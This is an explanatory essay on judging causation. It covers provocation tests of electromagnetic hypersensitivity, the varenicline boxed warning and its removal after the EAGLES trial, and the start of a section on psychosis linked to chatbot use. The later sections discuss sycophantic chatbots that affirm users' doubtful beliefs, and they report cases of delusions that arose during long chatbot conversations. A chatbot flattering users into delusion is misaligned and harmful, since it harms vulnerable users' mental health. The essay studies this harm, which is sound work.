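People with electromagnetic hypersensitivity have headaches, fatigue, poor sleep, trouble concentrating or other distress, which they attribute to weak electromagnetic fields from mobile phones, phone masts, wireless networks and household appliances. Many say they react within minutes. This makes their claim much easier to test than the claim that videos caused tics, because a researcher can switch a field on or off without telling them and see whether symptoms follow.

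According to *Electrohypersensitivity* (de Vocht and Röösli, 2025), the condition became prominent in the 1980s, when office workers, especially in Scandinavia, blamed computer screens for skin complaints. Headaches and sleep problems later became more common complaints. In surveys, 1.5% of Swedes reported the condition in 1997 and about 10% of Germans did in 2004. In Taiwan, the figure fell from 13% in 2007 to 4% in 2012. The rates show no clear relation to people's exposure.

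Most of these people seem to manage. A counselling project in German-speaking Switzerland received only about 70 requests for medical advice a year, even though its organisers advertised it. But the WHO's *Electromagnetic fields and public health* (2005) reports that some sufferers stop working, and Discover's *How to Convince People WiFi Is Making Them Sick* mentions people who moved to a remote West Virginia town that bans radio signals to protect nearby telescopes.

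### Why it is not a diagnosis

The WHO does not recognise electromagnetic hypersensitivity as a disease. The UK Health Security Agency, in its page *Electromagnetic fields* (updated May 2026), quotes a statement in which the WHO calls the condition "not a medical diagnosis" and doubts that it is a single medical problem. The agency itself advises that the symptoms matter, but that doctors should consider causes other than the fields. Belgium's health authority says on health.belgium.be that the condition is not in the ICD because nobody has found a way to measure the symptoms objectively or describe them as a separate illness.

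Electromagnetic hypersensitivity may not be a syndrome, because researchers have looked for groups of symptoms that go with particular devices, or with electromagnetic fields in general, and found none. The WHO prefers the name "idiopathic environmental intolerance attributed to electromagnetic fields". "Idiopathic" means that the cause is unknown, and "attributed to" means that patients believe the fields are the cause, whether or not they are right.

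Some authorities have paid disability benefits to people with the condition, and campaigners cite this as recognition. De Vocht and Röösli reply that such decisions concern how much a person's life is impaired and do not establish the cause.

### How a provocation test works

The main evidence about the cause comes from provocation tests, in which researchers try to bring on the symptoms under controlled conditions. A typical double-blind test has five steps:

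1. Researchers recruit people who say they are sensitive, and usually some healthy volunteers for comparison.
2. For each session, a random procedure selects either a real field or a sham, in which the equipment looks the same but emits nothing. Neither the participant nor the experimenter in the room knows which it is.
3. The participant sits near the equipment for a set time, rates any symptoms and guesses whether the field is on.
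4. After a break long enough for symptoms to fade, the participant repeats the session under the other condition.
5. Once all the sessions are over, the researchers reveal the order and check whether symptoms were worse with the real field and whether participants guessed better than chance.

*Are some people sensitive to mobile phone signals?* reports one such test, in which participants spent 50 minutes each with an ordinary phone signal, a signal that did not pulse, and no signal. They rated their headaches from 0 to 100. The headaches grew worse during the sessions and eased straight afterwards, but there was no strong evidence that the type of session made a difference.

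An early American experiment shows why experimenters have to hide their equipment. Of 100 patients, 16 repeatedly reacted to certain frequencies and never to sham exposure, but the machine and its operator were in the room. When the same group repeated the experiment with a screen blocking the patients' view, the effect disappeared.

### What the reviews found

*Electromagnetic Hypersensitivity* (Rubin, Das Munshi and Wessely, 2005) collected 31 blind or double-blind experiments on 725 people who reported being sensitive to electromagnetic fields. In 24 experiments, researchers found no sign that the fields caused the symptoms. The other seven gave some evidence that they did, but the original researchers failed to replicate two of those results, and three more looked like statistical accidents. The remaining two contradicted each other, with exposure improving people's mood in one and worsening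 it in the other.

Few participants could reliably tell a real field from a sham.

| Source of the field | Experiments | Sensitive participants | Sensitive people who could tell | Healthy people who could tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer screens | 13 | 213 | 2 of 99 | 1 of 32 |
| Mobile phones | 7 | 161 | 1 of 125 | No data |
| Other sources | 10 | 315 | 6 of 95 | 1 of 47 |

(The last of the 31 experiments tested 36 people whom researchers had classed as sensitive from a single questionnaire item. The detection columns cover only people for whom results were available.)

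The one person who succeeded in the mobile phone tests was right nine times out of nine. One person has a 1 in 512 chance of doing that by guessing, but among 125 people there is about a 22% chance that at least one will. In an earlier, unpublished study, the same researchers tested about 70 people in a similar way and found nobody who could succeed reliably.

Rubin and two colleagues updated the review in *Idiopathic environmental intolerance attributed to electromagnetic fields* (2010). They added 15 experiments, for a total of 46 with 1,175 sensitive volunteers, and again found no robust evidence that fields triggered the symptoms.

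*The effects of radiofrequency electromagnetic fields exposure on human self-reported symptoms* (Bosch-Capblanch, Esu and colleagues, 2024), a review commissioned by the WHO, covers 40 experiments on sensitive people and the general population. Germany's radiation protection office, the BfS, reports the results in its *Spotlight on EMF Research* (2024). In all ten comparisons of headaches, sleep problems and combined symptom scores, the difference between real and sham exposure was less than a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's scores vary), and none was statistically significant. Six pointed towards worse symptoms with the field on and four towards milder ones. Sensitive people were more likely than others to say a field was on, whether or not it was, so their overall accuracy was no better than chance.

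The evidence is stronger for some symptoms than others. The reviewers rated their certainty as high for combined symptoms in sensitive people exposed over the whole body, as they would be near a mast, and the results suggest that any harmful effect is small. They found only one study of headaches under the same conditions, and it could not rule out a moderate effect. They found no eligible experiments on sleep in sensitive people, although poor sleep is one of the most common complaints.

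### The nocebo effect

If the fields do not cause the symptoms, one possible cause is the nocebo effect, in which expecting harm produces symptoms. Researchers first noticed it in drug trials, where people given dummy pills reported side effects.

The simplest evidence comes from comparing blind tests with open ones, in which participants know whether the field is on. Eltiti, Wallace and colleagues (2007), in *Does Short-Term Exposure to Mobile Phone Base Station Signals Increase Symptoms*, gave 56 sensitive people and 120 others an open test and then a series of double-blind ones. Sensitive people felt worse with the signal on in the open test, but not in the double-blind ones. Cohen, Carlo and colleagues (2008), in *Sensitivity to Mobile Phone Base Station Signals*, argued that the blind data did show a reaction, but the pooled results for whole-body exposure in the WHO-commissioned review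 do not support this.

In 2018, Eltiti and colleagues re-analysed two of their experiments, sorting the sessions by whether participants believed the signal was on, and concluded that there was a nocebo effect. The re-analysis is weaker evidence than the open tests, because a participant who happens to get a headache may conclude that the signal is on. To show that the belief comes before the symptoms, an experimenter has to create the belief.

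Witthöft and Rubin (2013), in *Are media warnings about the adverse health effects of modern life self-fulfilling?*, tested whether a television report could lead people to experience symptoms. They randomly assigned 76 people to watch part of a BBC documentary about the dangers of wi-fi and 71 to watch a report on the security of mobile data. Everyone then put on a headband with an antenna. The researchers said they were testing a new kind of wi-fi, asked participants to monitor their bodies and left them for 15 minutes with a wi-fi symbol flashing on a laptop. Although there was no signal, 82 of the 147 participants (56%) reported symptoms they attributed to the supposed wi-fi, and two asked to stop early.

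The documentary had a smaller effect than the researchers had expected. It made people more worried about electromagnetic fields, but it increased symptoms mainly in those who were already anxious. Many people who watched the neutral report also felt ill. Witthöft told Discover that the experiment would have been stronger with a third group who wore no headband and just paid attention to their bodies, since anyone who does that for 15 minutes may notice a tingle. The university's press release, which Medical Xpress published as *The nocebo effect* (2013), went well beyond these results in saying that sensational reports could significantly affect the health of "large sections of the population".

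Later film experiments have had mixed results. The most recent, *What is the effect of alarmist media and radiofrequency electromagnetic field* (Verrender, Wallace and colleagues, 2025), showed 144 healthy people either an alarming film or a science programme, then told them truthfully whether they were being exposed, with a beeping meter to confirm when the field was on. Symptom scores, which add up 34 symptoms worth up to 100 points each, rose by 138 points among those who knew the field was on and fell by 48 among those who knew it was off. The alarming film made people more worried but had no detectable effect on their symptoms, so knowing that the field is on apparently matters much more than seeing such a film.

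This evidence does not prove that people first develop the condition through the nocebo effect. *Electromagnetic hypersensitivity: a critical review of explanatory hypotheses* points out that anyone can respond to suggestion in a laboratory, and that nobody had followed healthy people for long enough after an alarming report to see whether they became lastingly ill. De Vocht and Röösli favour another explanation, in which people are already unwell, look for a reason and settle on electromagnetic fields. This fits the accounts in *A qualitative approach to experiential knowledge identified in focus groups*, in which sufferers had often reached the diagnosis themselves after seeing many doctors. Tausk proposed a similar order for delusions about machines, in which the strange sensations came first and the machine later. The two explanations are compatible, because someone who has blamed a router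 for old headaches may then get new ones on seeing a router.

### Objections to the tests

Campaigners and some scientists say the tests used the wrong fields, because most experimenters tried only one or two signals and each sufferer may react to a different one. This was a fair criticism of the early work. Researchers have since let participants choose the signal that affects them, confirmed in an open session that they react to it, and run tests in participants' homes. They still found nobody who was sensitive under blind conditions.

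*The Critical Importance of Molecular Biomarkers and Imaging* adds that fields from other sources in the test room may have spoiled the comparison. Rubin and colleagues had already answered this objection, noting that sufferers say they notice phones and masts in daily life, where such background fields are everywhere, and that several experimenters had shielded their test rooms anyway.

French researchers went furthest in addressing critics' objections by designing a test together with sufferers, described in *Exposure Perception and Symptom Reporting in Idiopathic Environmental Intolerance* (2025). Of 47 volunteers, 16 completed all 12 double-blind sessions. One of the 16 was mostly right about when the field was on, and that person's symptoms showed a borderline match with the exposure. One such result among 16 people could easily be luck, and the obvious next step is to retest that volunteer.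 In half of the volunteers, symptoms varied with how sure they were that the field was on.

Delayed reactions are a more serious problem. Some sufferers say their symptoms last for days, so a reaction to one session could continue into the next and hide a real difference. Rubin and colleagues found at least two experiments in which this seemed to have happened. Longer breaks between sessions can fix this, but an hour-long test cannot detect an illness that takes years to develop. For that, researchers have to compare people with different levels of exposure in ordinary life. *The effects of radiofrequency electromagnetic fields exposure on tinnitus, migraine and non-specific symptoms* (Röösli, Dongus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed such studies for the WHO and found no indication of harm, though with much less certainty than the experiments provide. The experiments therefore address the claim,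 made by many sufferers, that they react within minutes, but long-term effects remain less certain.

These experiments only partly answer the objection about volunteers. Participants classed as sensitive had diagnosed themselves, so the results of a few truly sensitive people could be hidden among those of many who are not. Testing each person repeatedly solves this problem, but only for people who stay in the study. In Eltiti and colleagues' experiment, 12 of the 56 sensitive participants withdrew after the open session, compared with 6 of the 120 others, and those who felt worst may have been the most likely to leave. Some critics say that truly sensitive people would never take part. De Vocht and Röösli note that nobody can test this claim without another way to identify such people.

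### Real suffering, wrong cause

Participants in these experiments had real headaches during sham exposure, which shows that people can be ill and mistaken about the cause. In *Electrohypersensitivity is always real*, Pitron, Haanes and colleagues object to the assumption that an illness is real only if doctors can trace it to a physical fault. They also distinguish whether electromagnetic fields can harm anyone from whether they cause these patients' symptoms, two questions that campaigners often conflate. The first needs animal studies and long-term research on large populations, and they do not claim that it is settled. On the second, the provocation tests indicate that the fields very probably do not cause the symptoms.

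Cognitive behavioural therapy has helped some patients, partly by getting them to face the things they fear. Pitron and colleagues warn that advising people to avoid phones and routers works against this and may make them worse. De Vocht and Röösli still want families and employers to make reasonable allowances, which is kind but may reinforce the fear.

### What could carry over to chatbots

Researchers could study chatbots using random, blinded assignment, and some have begun running experiments of this general kind. They might give half of a group of volunteers a chatbot that readily agrees with them and the other half one that politely questions doubtful claims, without saying what differs. Staff who did not know which version each volunteer had would then assess sleep, mood, time spent with other people and how firmly the volunteer held certain beliefs. Volunteers could also guess which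 version they had, as participants do in a provocation test, so researchers could check how well the blinding worked.

A similar blinded test would not work perfectly for chatbots, because anyone can notice flattery in a way that nobody can feel a wi-fi signal. There is also no sham conversation that lacks only the active ingredient, so researchers can compare one style of reply with another much more easily than they can compare a chatbot with no chatbot.

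Provocation tests mostly can't be used to study psychosis itself. A headache from a provocation test fades within hours or days, but a psychotic episode can lead to someone losing their job or dying, so no ethics committee should let researchers encourage delusions in vulnerable people. Researchers also couldn't switch psychosis on and off 12 times in the same person. And if one user in 10,000 became psychotic during a trial, a trial of 2,000 people would probably have no cases. Researchers would have to measure milder changes that may come before psychosis, and they might be wrong about which ones do.

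A safer design is to test an improvement. A company that plans to make its chatbot less sycophantic could introduce the change for a random half of users first and compare the two groups. Nobody would receive a more harmful version than the current one. The test could include enough users to detect uncommon harms, if the company had a lawful way to learn about their health.

The nocebo effect also plays a limited role in reports of harm from chatbots. Warnings could make anxious users feel worse, and publicity can increase the number of reports without any increase in harm. Showing that a symptom has a psychological cause counts against blaming a wi-fi router, because routers are alleged to act on the body directly. But the same finding would not rule out harm from a chatbot, which is alleged to act through what it leads people to believe.

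## Varenicline: how a drug warning was raised and withdrawn

In the late 1950s and early 1960s, thousands of women who had taken the sedative thalidomide during pregnancy gave birth to babies with missing or shortened limbs. No authority was collecting doctors' reports of suspected side effects, and it took years for anyone to connect the cases. Governments responded by setting up reporting schemes, and in 1968 the WHO began to pool reports from different countries.

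These schemes still rely on spontaneous reports, which clinicians, patients and companies send in unprompted when they suspect a drug has caused harm. Limb defects like these are so rare that a few cases stand out. Depression and suicidal thoughts are common, so it is much harder to tell whether a drug has added to them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced this problem with varenicline, a stop-smoking pill that Pfizer sells as Chantix. The FDA approved it in 2006, required a boxed warning (the agency's most prominent kind) about psychiatric harm in 2009, and removed that warning in 2016.

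### What a report contains

To count, a report needs only an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected product and a suspected harm. The reporter does not have to show that the product caused the harm. American doctors and patients can report directly to the FDA, and manufacturers must forward the reports they receive (Omachonu, Uzuh and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Pharmacovigilance for Neuropsychiatric Therapies*).

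People describe the same harm in different words, so coders translate each description into standard terms from MedDRA, an international medical dictionary for regulators. Analysts then group the terms. In *Suicidal Behavior and Depression in Smoking Cessation Treatments*, Moore, Furberg and colleagues (2011) counted a report as suicidal or self-injurious behaviour if it contained any of 11 terms, and as depression if it contained any of 22 others. These lists serve as case definitions, so the number of cases counted depends on which terms they include.

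### The first reports

In the main trials before approval, 3,940 people took varenicline, but only 1,070 of them took the recommended dose, so a rare side effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

Reports of harm arrived soon after varenicline went on sale. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American non-profit organisation, ranks drugs by the number of serious injuries reported to the FDA. According to In Vivo Blog (2008), varenicline passed 100 such reports in the last quarter of 2006, ranked third among all drugs by the second quarter of 2007 and ranked first by the end of that year. Some reports concerned psychosis. In 2007, the psychiatrist Robert Freedman wrote in the *American Journal of Psychiatry* about schizophrenia that had worsened on varenicline.

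In September 2007 a neighbour killed the musician Carter Albrecht, who had been ranting and banging on the neighbour's door. Albrecht's girlfriend blamed varenicline, and D Magazine describes many similar reports after the story spread. In Vivo Blog suggested that publicity had pushed the drug up ISMP's ranking. Publicity probably contributed, but it cannot explain the whole rise, because varenicline already ranked third before Albrecht died.

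That November the FDA told the public that it was investigating. Its *Early Communication About an Ongoing Safety Review* said that many patients had developed low mood or suicidal thoughts within days or weeks of starting the drug. The agency had not concluded that varenicline was responsible, and it said that alcohol seemed to have played a part in Albrecht's death.

The agency then reviewed every report of suicidal thoughts or behaviour up to late November 2007. The FDA's *The Smoking Cessation Aids Varenicline (Marketed as Chantix) and Bupropion* (2009) describes 153 reports for varenicline and 75 for bupropion, an antidepressant also prescribed for quitting smoking. The varenicline reports included 19 deaths, according to Psychiatric News. Symptoms typically began within two weeks. Half of the varenicline patients had a psychiatric history, a quarter had none, and the history of the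 rest was not reported.

### Did the drug cause this case?

Assessors check whether the harm went away when the patient stopped taking the drug (dechallenge). If it did, the drug is more likely to be the cause. They also check whether the harm returned when the patient took the drug again (rechallenge). A return is much stronger evidence, but no doctor should deliberately restart a drug that may have made someone suicidal, so this evidence mostly comes from patients who restart on their own.

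In about 35% of the varenicline reports, symptoms eased after the patient stopped taking the drug. One of these reports came from a 30-year-old woman who became depressed, panicky and suicidal after five days on a low dose. She felt like herself again about 36 hours after she stopped.

Many assessors record their conclusion using the WHO-UMC system. UMC stands for the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which runs the WHO's international database of reports.

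| Category | What the assessor finds |
|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing, no other explanation, improvement on stopping and, where needed, a return of the harm on restarting |
| Probable | Reasonable timing, other explanations unlikely, improvement on stopping |
| Possible | Reasonable timing, but an illness or another drug could also explain the harm |
| Unlikely | Timing that makes a link improbable, and another plausible explanation |
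| Conditional | Too little information so far, with more on the way |
| Unassessable | Missing or contradictory information that nobody can supply |

The woman's case is at least "possible". An assessor might call it "probable" because she recovered so fast, but the FDA's summary does not say whether she had started smoking again. If she had, the nicotine could have ended her symptoms.

Experts often face choices like this. In *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three specialists classified 337 pairs of a drug and a suspected harm by how likely the drug was to have caused the harm. They disagreed too often in a first trial run, and reached good agreement only after discussing how to interpret the categories. The best AI model matched their verdict about 80% of the time but did badly on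 "possible", the category that many psychiatric reports would fall into. "Certain" is rarely available, since only 0.4% of almost 1.5 million reports from the FDA's 2024 data recorded that the harm returned when the patient took the drug again.

### Smoking and nicotine withdrawal

Almost everyone who takes varenicline is trying to stop smoking, and nicotine withdrawal can cause low mood, irritability and anxiety. Some studies have also found more suicidal thoughts among smokers than among other people. This creates confounding, in which something that accompanies an exposure causes some or all of the harm attributed to it. Even if symptoms disappear completely after a patient stops the drug (a positive dechallenge), confounding can't be ruled out, because withdrawal also fades with time.

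The FDA had two reasons to doubt that nicotine withdrawal explained all the reported symptoms. Some patients had not stopped smoking when their symptoms began, and the agency found no clear link between nicotine patches and suicidal thoughts or behaviour. However, patches should make withdrawal milder because they supply nicotine, so they are an imperfect comparison for varenicline, which contains none.

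On 1 July 2009, before the evidence was certain, the FDA (2009) required boxed warnings on varenicline and bupropion about hostility, agitation, depressed mood and suicidal thoughts or actions. By then it had received reports of 98 suicides and 188 attempted suicides among people taking varenicline. It called the risk of serious harm "small, but real" and told doctors to weigh it against the dangers of smoking. It also ordered the manufacturers to run a large trial.

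Britain's medicines regulator, by contrast, advised in the same year that there was no clear evidence that varenicline increased the risk of self-harm, according to the NHS's *Varenicline Chantix label to be updated to include potential alcohol interaction*.

### Comparing one drug's reports with another's

Analysts can compare drugs without deciding whether each individual case was genuine. They look for disproportionality, which means that a harm makes up a larger share of the reports for one product than of the reports for others. The simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

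PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]

The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Reports of suicidal thoughts | Reports of other harms | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | a = 30 | b = 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 500 | d = 99,500 | 100,000 |

If suicidal thoughts make up 3% of the reports for drug X and 0.5% of the reports for other drugs, the ratio is 6. A common rule of thumb is to investigate when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases and a statistical test makes chance an unlikely explanation. The ratio is calculated only from reports, so it would be the same whether drug X had ten thousand users or ten million. A ratio of 6 therefore does not mean that drug X makes suicidal thoughts six times as likely.

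Moore, who worked at ISMP, and colleagues applied this reasoning to serious American reports from 1998 to September 2010. Suicidal behaviour, self-injury or depression appeared in 2,925 of the 9,575 reports for varenicline (31%) and 95 of the 1,917 for nicotine replacement products such as patches and gum (5%). These counts give a PRR of about 6.2. Moore and colleagues instead used the odds ratio, a/b divided by c/d, which was 8.4.

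They tested the result in several ways. As a baseline for people who were not quitting smoking, they examined reports for three common antibiotics and found that only 1% mentioned these harms. Excluding patients who were taking other drugs with suicide warnings made little difference. Headache and pain made up a similar share of reports for varenicline, bupropion and nicotine replacement, as expected if the reports were broadly comparable. They concluded that varenicline was unsuitable as a first choice for stopping smoking.

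The headache test was a good idea, but it could not show whether publicity about suicide had prompted reports of suicide, because newspapers were not warning people about headaches.

The result also depends on which drugs are used for comparison. Omachonu and colleagues describe an analysis of esketamine, a nasal spray for depression that has not responded to other drugs. Suicide was heavily over-represented in reports about esketamine when researchers compared it with every other drug in the database. When they compared it with venlafaxine, another antidepressant, the excess of completed suicides was no longer apparent. People who need esketamine are already at high risk of suicide, unlike most people who take, say, an antibiotic.

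### What the reports leave out

Most side effects are never reported to a regulator. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found that a median of 94% of adverse reactions went unreported, with the middle half of the estimates between 82% and 98%. This median is an unreliable basis for correcting the count, because 100 reports would represent about 560 cases if 82% went unreported and 5,000 if 98% did. Omachonu and colleagues also point out that nobody has a comparable estimate for psychiatric harm. Stigma may keep some patients from reporting symptoms, and doctors may blame a new symptom on an illness they already know about.

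Reports can also go missing after someone has filed them. *Chantix and faulty adverse-event reporting* (Cohen, 2011), by ISMP's president, describes how Pfizer sent the FDA 150 reports of suicide, some dating back to 2007, in the appendix to a quarterly report. Pfizer should have sent each one separately within 15 days. Until 2010 the FDA's database contained only 122 suicides for varenicline, so analysts were working with fewer than half of the cases. The FDA said the missing reports would not have changed its view of the drug. That may be true, because it had already issued its strongest warning, but the reports might have mattered a good deal in 2008.

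Publicity creates the opposite problem, stimulated reporting, which is a rise in reports without any rise in harm. Suppose a news story leads 60 more users of the invented drug X to report suicidal thoughts they would otherwise have kept to themselves. The drug now has 90 such reports out of 1,060, and its PRR rises from 6 to 17, although it is no more dangerous. An official warning can have the same effect, and more than a year of Moore and colleagues' data came after the boxed warning.

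Finally, the database does not record how many people took the drug without trouble. According to Medical Economics' *Chantix under fire*, ISMP counted 988 serious reports about varenicline in the last quarter of 2007, and Pfizer replied that more than 5.5 million Americans had used it. Dividing the first number by the second does not give the risk, because the reports cover three months, the user count covers the whole time since launch, and an unknown share of cases is missing. Even a correct rate would mean little without knowing how often smokers become suicidal when they are quitting without the drug.

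### Searching health records

Active surveillance avoids some of these problems by searching records that already exist. The FDA's Sentinel System sends questions to insurers and health systems, which search their own insurance claims and patient records. Analysts can count everyone who started a drug, see how many later went to hospital after a suicide attempt, and compare that rate with the rate among people who started a different drug. A case counts even if nobody suspected the drug. Because analysts know how many people started the drug, they can also compare the number of cases with the number expected from the background rate.

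Sentinel was still in its early stages in 2009, but other researchers could already work this way. NEJM Clinician describes a British study that followed more than 80,000 people who began varenicline, bupropion or nicotine replacement between 2006 and 2008, looking for self-harm and suicide until three months after their last prescription. Moore and colleagues say that a British study of medical records found no association with varenicline, but argue that such databases record these events poorly. Their criticism is reasonable, because medical records usually show suicide attempts but often omit a week of suicidal thoughts. Omachonu and colleagues report that software can now find side effects in doctors' free-text notes with good accuracy, though it still cannot find side effects that patients never mentioned.

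Studies of health records cannot remove every difference between the groups either. In *Neuropsychiatric safety and efficacy of varenicline, bupropion, and nicotine patch in smokers*, Anthenelli, Benowitz and colleagues (2016) explain that doctors who had heard about the risk may have steered their sicker patients towards patches, which would make varenicline look safer than it was. A warning can therefore inflate the number of spontaneous reports while biasing studies of health records in the other direction.

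The FDA's *Safety review update of Chantix (varenicline) and risk of neuropsychiatric adverse events* (2011) covered two more such studies, which the agency had sponsored, but the agency kept the boxed warning. In 2014 Pfizer asked the FDA to remove the warning, citing observational studies and pooled results from earlier trials. The FDA's advisers preferred to wait for the trial the agency had ordered, according to Pharmacy Times' *FDA Panel Recommends Removing Boxed Warning from Chantix Label*.

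### The EAGLES trial

That trial was EAGLES (Evaluating Adverse Events in a Global Smoking Cessation Study). Anthenelli and colleagues randomly assigned 8,144 smokers in 16 countries to varenicline, bupropion, nicotine patches or a placebo. Everyone took two kinds of pill and wore a patch, at most one of which was active, so neither participants nor staff knew who was getting which treatment. Treatment lasted 12 weeks, with 12 more weeks of follow-up. Since everyone was trying to quit, smoking and withdrawal should have affected the groups about equally at the start. Half the participants had a psychiatric disorder, mostly depression or bipolar disorder, which had to be stable or in remission.

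The researchers based their main measure on the spontaneous reports. It covered 16 kinds of psychiatric symptom, including agitation, hallucinations and suicidal thoughts. Anxiety, depression, hostility and feeling abnormal are common in people giving up smoking, so those four counted only when severe. The other 12 counted when moderate or severe. Interviewers asked about symptoms at every visit instead of waiting for participants to report them.

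| | Varenicline | Bupropion | Nicotine patch | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No psychiatric history | 13 of 990 (1.3%) | 22 of 989 (2.2%) | 25 of 1,006 (2.5%) | 24 of 999 (2.4%) |
| Psychiatric history | 67 of 1,026 (6.5%) | 68 of 1,017 (6.7%) | 53 of 1,016 (5.2%) | 50 of 1,015 (4.9%) |

Among people without a psychiatric history, those taking varenicline had fewer of these symptoms than those taking placebo. This is strong evidence against the large risk the reports had suggested.

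The result is less clear for people with a psychiatric history. Their rate of events was about 1.6 percentage points higher on varenicline than on placebo, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.4 points lower to 3.6 points higher. The drug might have no effect, or it might harm as many as 36 in every 1,000 such patients. Severe events were about equally common, with 14 on varenicline and 13 on placebo.

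Beard, Jackson and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of risk of neuropsychiatric adverse events*, asked whether EAGLES had found evidence of no effect or had merely failed to find an effect. They compared how well the data fitted no increase in risk with how well they fitted an increase of about 75%. No increase fitted about 12 times better for people without a psychiatric history, but only about twice as well for people with one, which Beard and colleagues call inconclusive. Several of the researchers, including Pfizer employees, had also run EAGLES.

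The result also depends on which symptoms are counted. *Antidepressants for smoking cessation*, a Cochrane review, concluded that bupropion increases psychiatric side effects, even though more than 95% of its data on these effects came from EAGLES. The review counted mild symptoms, which the trial's main measure left out.

Even 8,000 people were too few to study the rarest harms. One participant, who was on placebo and had no psychiatric history, died by suicide, and only 11 had an event that the researchers coded as psychosis. The trial also did not include people whose psychiatric illness was unstable or who were at imminent risk of suicide.

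### Removing the warning

When the FDA's advisers met in September 2016, ten voted to remove the boxed warning, four to modify it and five to keep it, according to The Hospitalist's *FDA panel gives nod to removing boxed warning on varenicline*. Celia Winchell, who led the FDA's clinical team, complained that many of Pfizer's descriptions of individual cases lacked detail and seemed computer-generated. Pfizer had also dropped the data from two overseas sites because of reporting problems. Rajesh Narendran, a psychiatrist on the panel, worried that people would take the warning's removal to mean that the drug was now safe.

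The FDA (2016) removed the boxed warning that December. The agency's count included more events than the published one and showed a wider gap between varenicline (12.2% affected) and placebo (9.5%) among people with a psychiatric history. Most of the people affected had not needed hospital treatment. The FDA concluded that the risk was lower than it had suspected but still present, especially in people with a mental illness, so it kept an ordinary warning on the label and added the trial's results.

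That seems the right outcome, because the evidence no longer justified the FDA's strongest warning but still justified some warning. Some uncertainty about suicidal thoughts remains. *Nicotine receptor partial agonists for smoking cessation*, another Cochrane review, combined two trials and found suicidal thoughts five times as common with varenicline as with nicotine replacement. But the confidence interval ran from slightly less common to 29 times as common, so we can conclude very little from this estimate.

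### What the warning may have cost

EAGLES also found that 21.8% of people on varenicline stayed off cigarettes from week 9 to week 24, compared with 15.7% on patches and 9.4% on placebo. If the warning led 1,000 smokers to use patches instead of varenicline, about 60 fewer of them would have quit for that long, or about 120 fewer if they used nothing. Had they taken varenicline, some of these people would have relapsed later, but others would have avoided cancer or heart disease.

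Nobody in these debates had a good estimate of how many smokers the warning deterred from taking varenicline. Several of the FDA's advisers said it discouraged doctors and patients, and the psychiatrist David Pickar told the panel he had never seen a patient with schizophrenia on the drug. This evidence was anecdotal. Bad publicity had also started before the boxed warning was added in 2009, so the warning cannot fully explain why people avoided the drug.

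The harm probably fell heavily on people with mental illness, who smoke at two to three times the usual rate. The EAGLES results suggest that if 1,000 of them were given varenicline instead of patches, about 53 more would be not smoking and about 12 more would have a moderate or severe psychiatric event, though the true number of extra events could be zero. Most patients would reasonably accept those odds, but the choice is closer for someone who has recently been suicidal.

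The FDA did not have these figures in 2009. It had hundreds of reports, many of symptoms that began soon after the first pill and some of people who recovered after stopping. The drug acts on the brain, and there had been few trials in the patients most likely to be vulnerable. The FDA also knew that many more cases had probably gone unreported. Warning people while leaving the drug on sale was a reasonable response, even though the risk turned out to be smaller than it looked. The need for a boxed warning is more debatable, given that British officials had seen no clear evidence of self-harm.

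The delay afterwards is harder to defend. EAGLES did not enrol its first participant until November 2011, more than two years after the FDA ordered the trial, and its results came out in 2016. Meanwhile, the harm from warning too little was easier to see than the harm from warning too much. A relative or doctor may report that someone became suicidal on a drug, but nobody files a report when someone avoids the drug, keeps smoking and dies of lung cancer 20 years later.

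### Antidepressants in young people

Another psychiatric warning from the same decade held up. In October 2004 the FDA ordered a boxed warning on all antidepressants about suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children and adolescents. Confounding was as serious a problem as with varenicline, because depression itself makes people suicidal.

In this case the FDA had trial data before it acted. According to Omachonu and colleagues, it pooled 24 placebo-controlled trials with more than 4,400 young patients. Suicidal thinking or behaviour occurred in 4% of those on antidepressants and 2% of those on placebo, and nobody died by suicide. Because patients were randomly assigned, both groups should have been about equally depressed at the start, so the illness could not easily explain the difference. A later analysis found a raised risk in adults under 25 but not in older ones, and the FDA extended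 the warning to young adults.

Bupropion's boxed warning covered both its use for stopping smoking and the link between antidepressants and suicidality. In 2016 the FDA removed the part about stopping smoking, along with varenicline's boxed warning, but kept the part about antidepressants.

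## Psychosis associated with AI chatbots

AI-associated psychosis is psychosis that begins or worsens while someone is using a chatbot, whether or not the chatbot is the cause. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in a 2023 editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that chatbots might bring on delusions in people prone to psychosis. According to PsyPost, he thought the conflict between a chatbot seeming alive and its user knowing that it is a machine could set off psychosis in someone already predisposed to it. According to *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, he also thought that people's poor understanding of the technology left room for paranoia.

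This was a conjecture, not based on any patients. Users and especially their relatives then began writing to him about their experiences, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. Between May and August 2025, Rolling Stone, Futurism, the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal published accounts of people who had lost touch with reality during long conversations with chatbots.

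*Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with no earlier psychiatric diagnosis who started by using ChatGPT for his son's assignment. Within three weeks he was convinced that he had invented a groundbreaking mathematical formula. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) retells the story of a 35-year-old man with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia who believed that OpenAI's executives had killed an AI character called Juliet. He died after attacking police with a knife.

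The second man was already ill, so his story can only suggest that a chatbot made his illness worse. In the first man's case, a chatbot may have made a healthy person ill, but newspapers can rarely establish this because reporters seldom see a full medical and family history. Psychiatrists can establish it, and they have now published several cases.

### Two patients

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the first cases, from San Francisco. Ms. A was a 26-year-old medical professional with depression, anxiety and ADHD. She took the antidepressant venlafaxine and the stimulant methylphenidate, and had never had psychosis or mania. After going without sleep while on call, she began using GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Among other things, she wanted to know whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind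 an AI version of himself.

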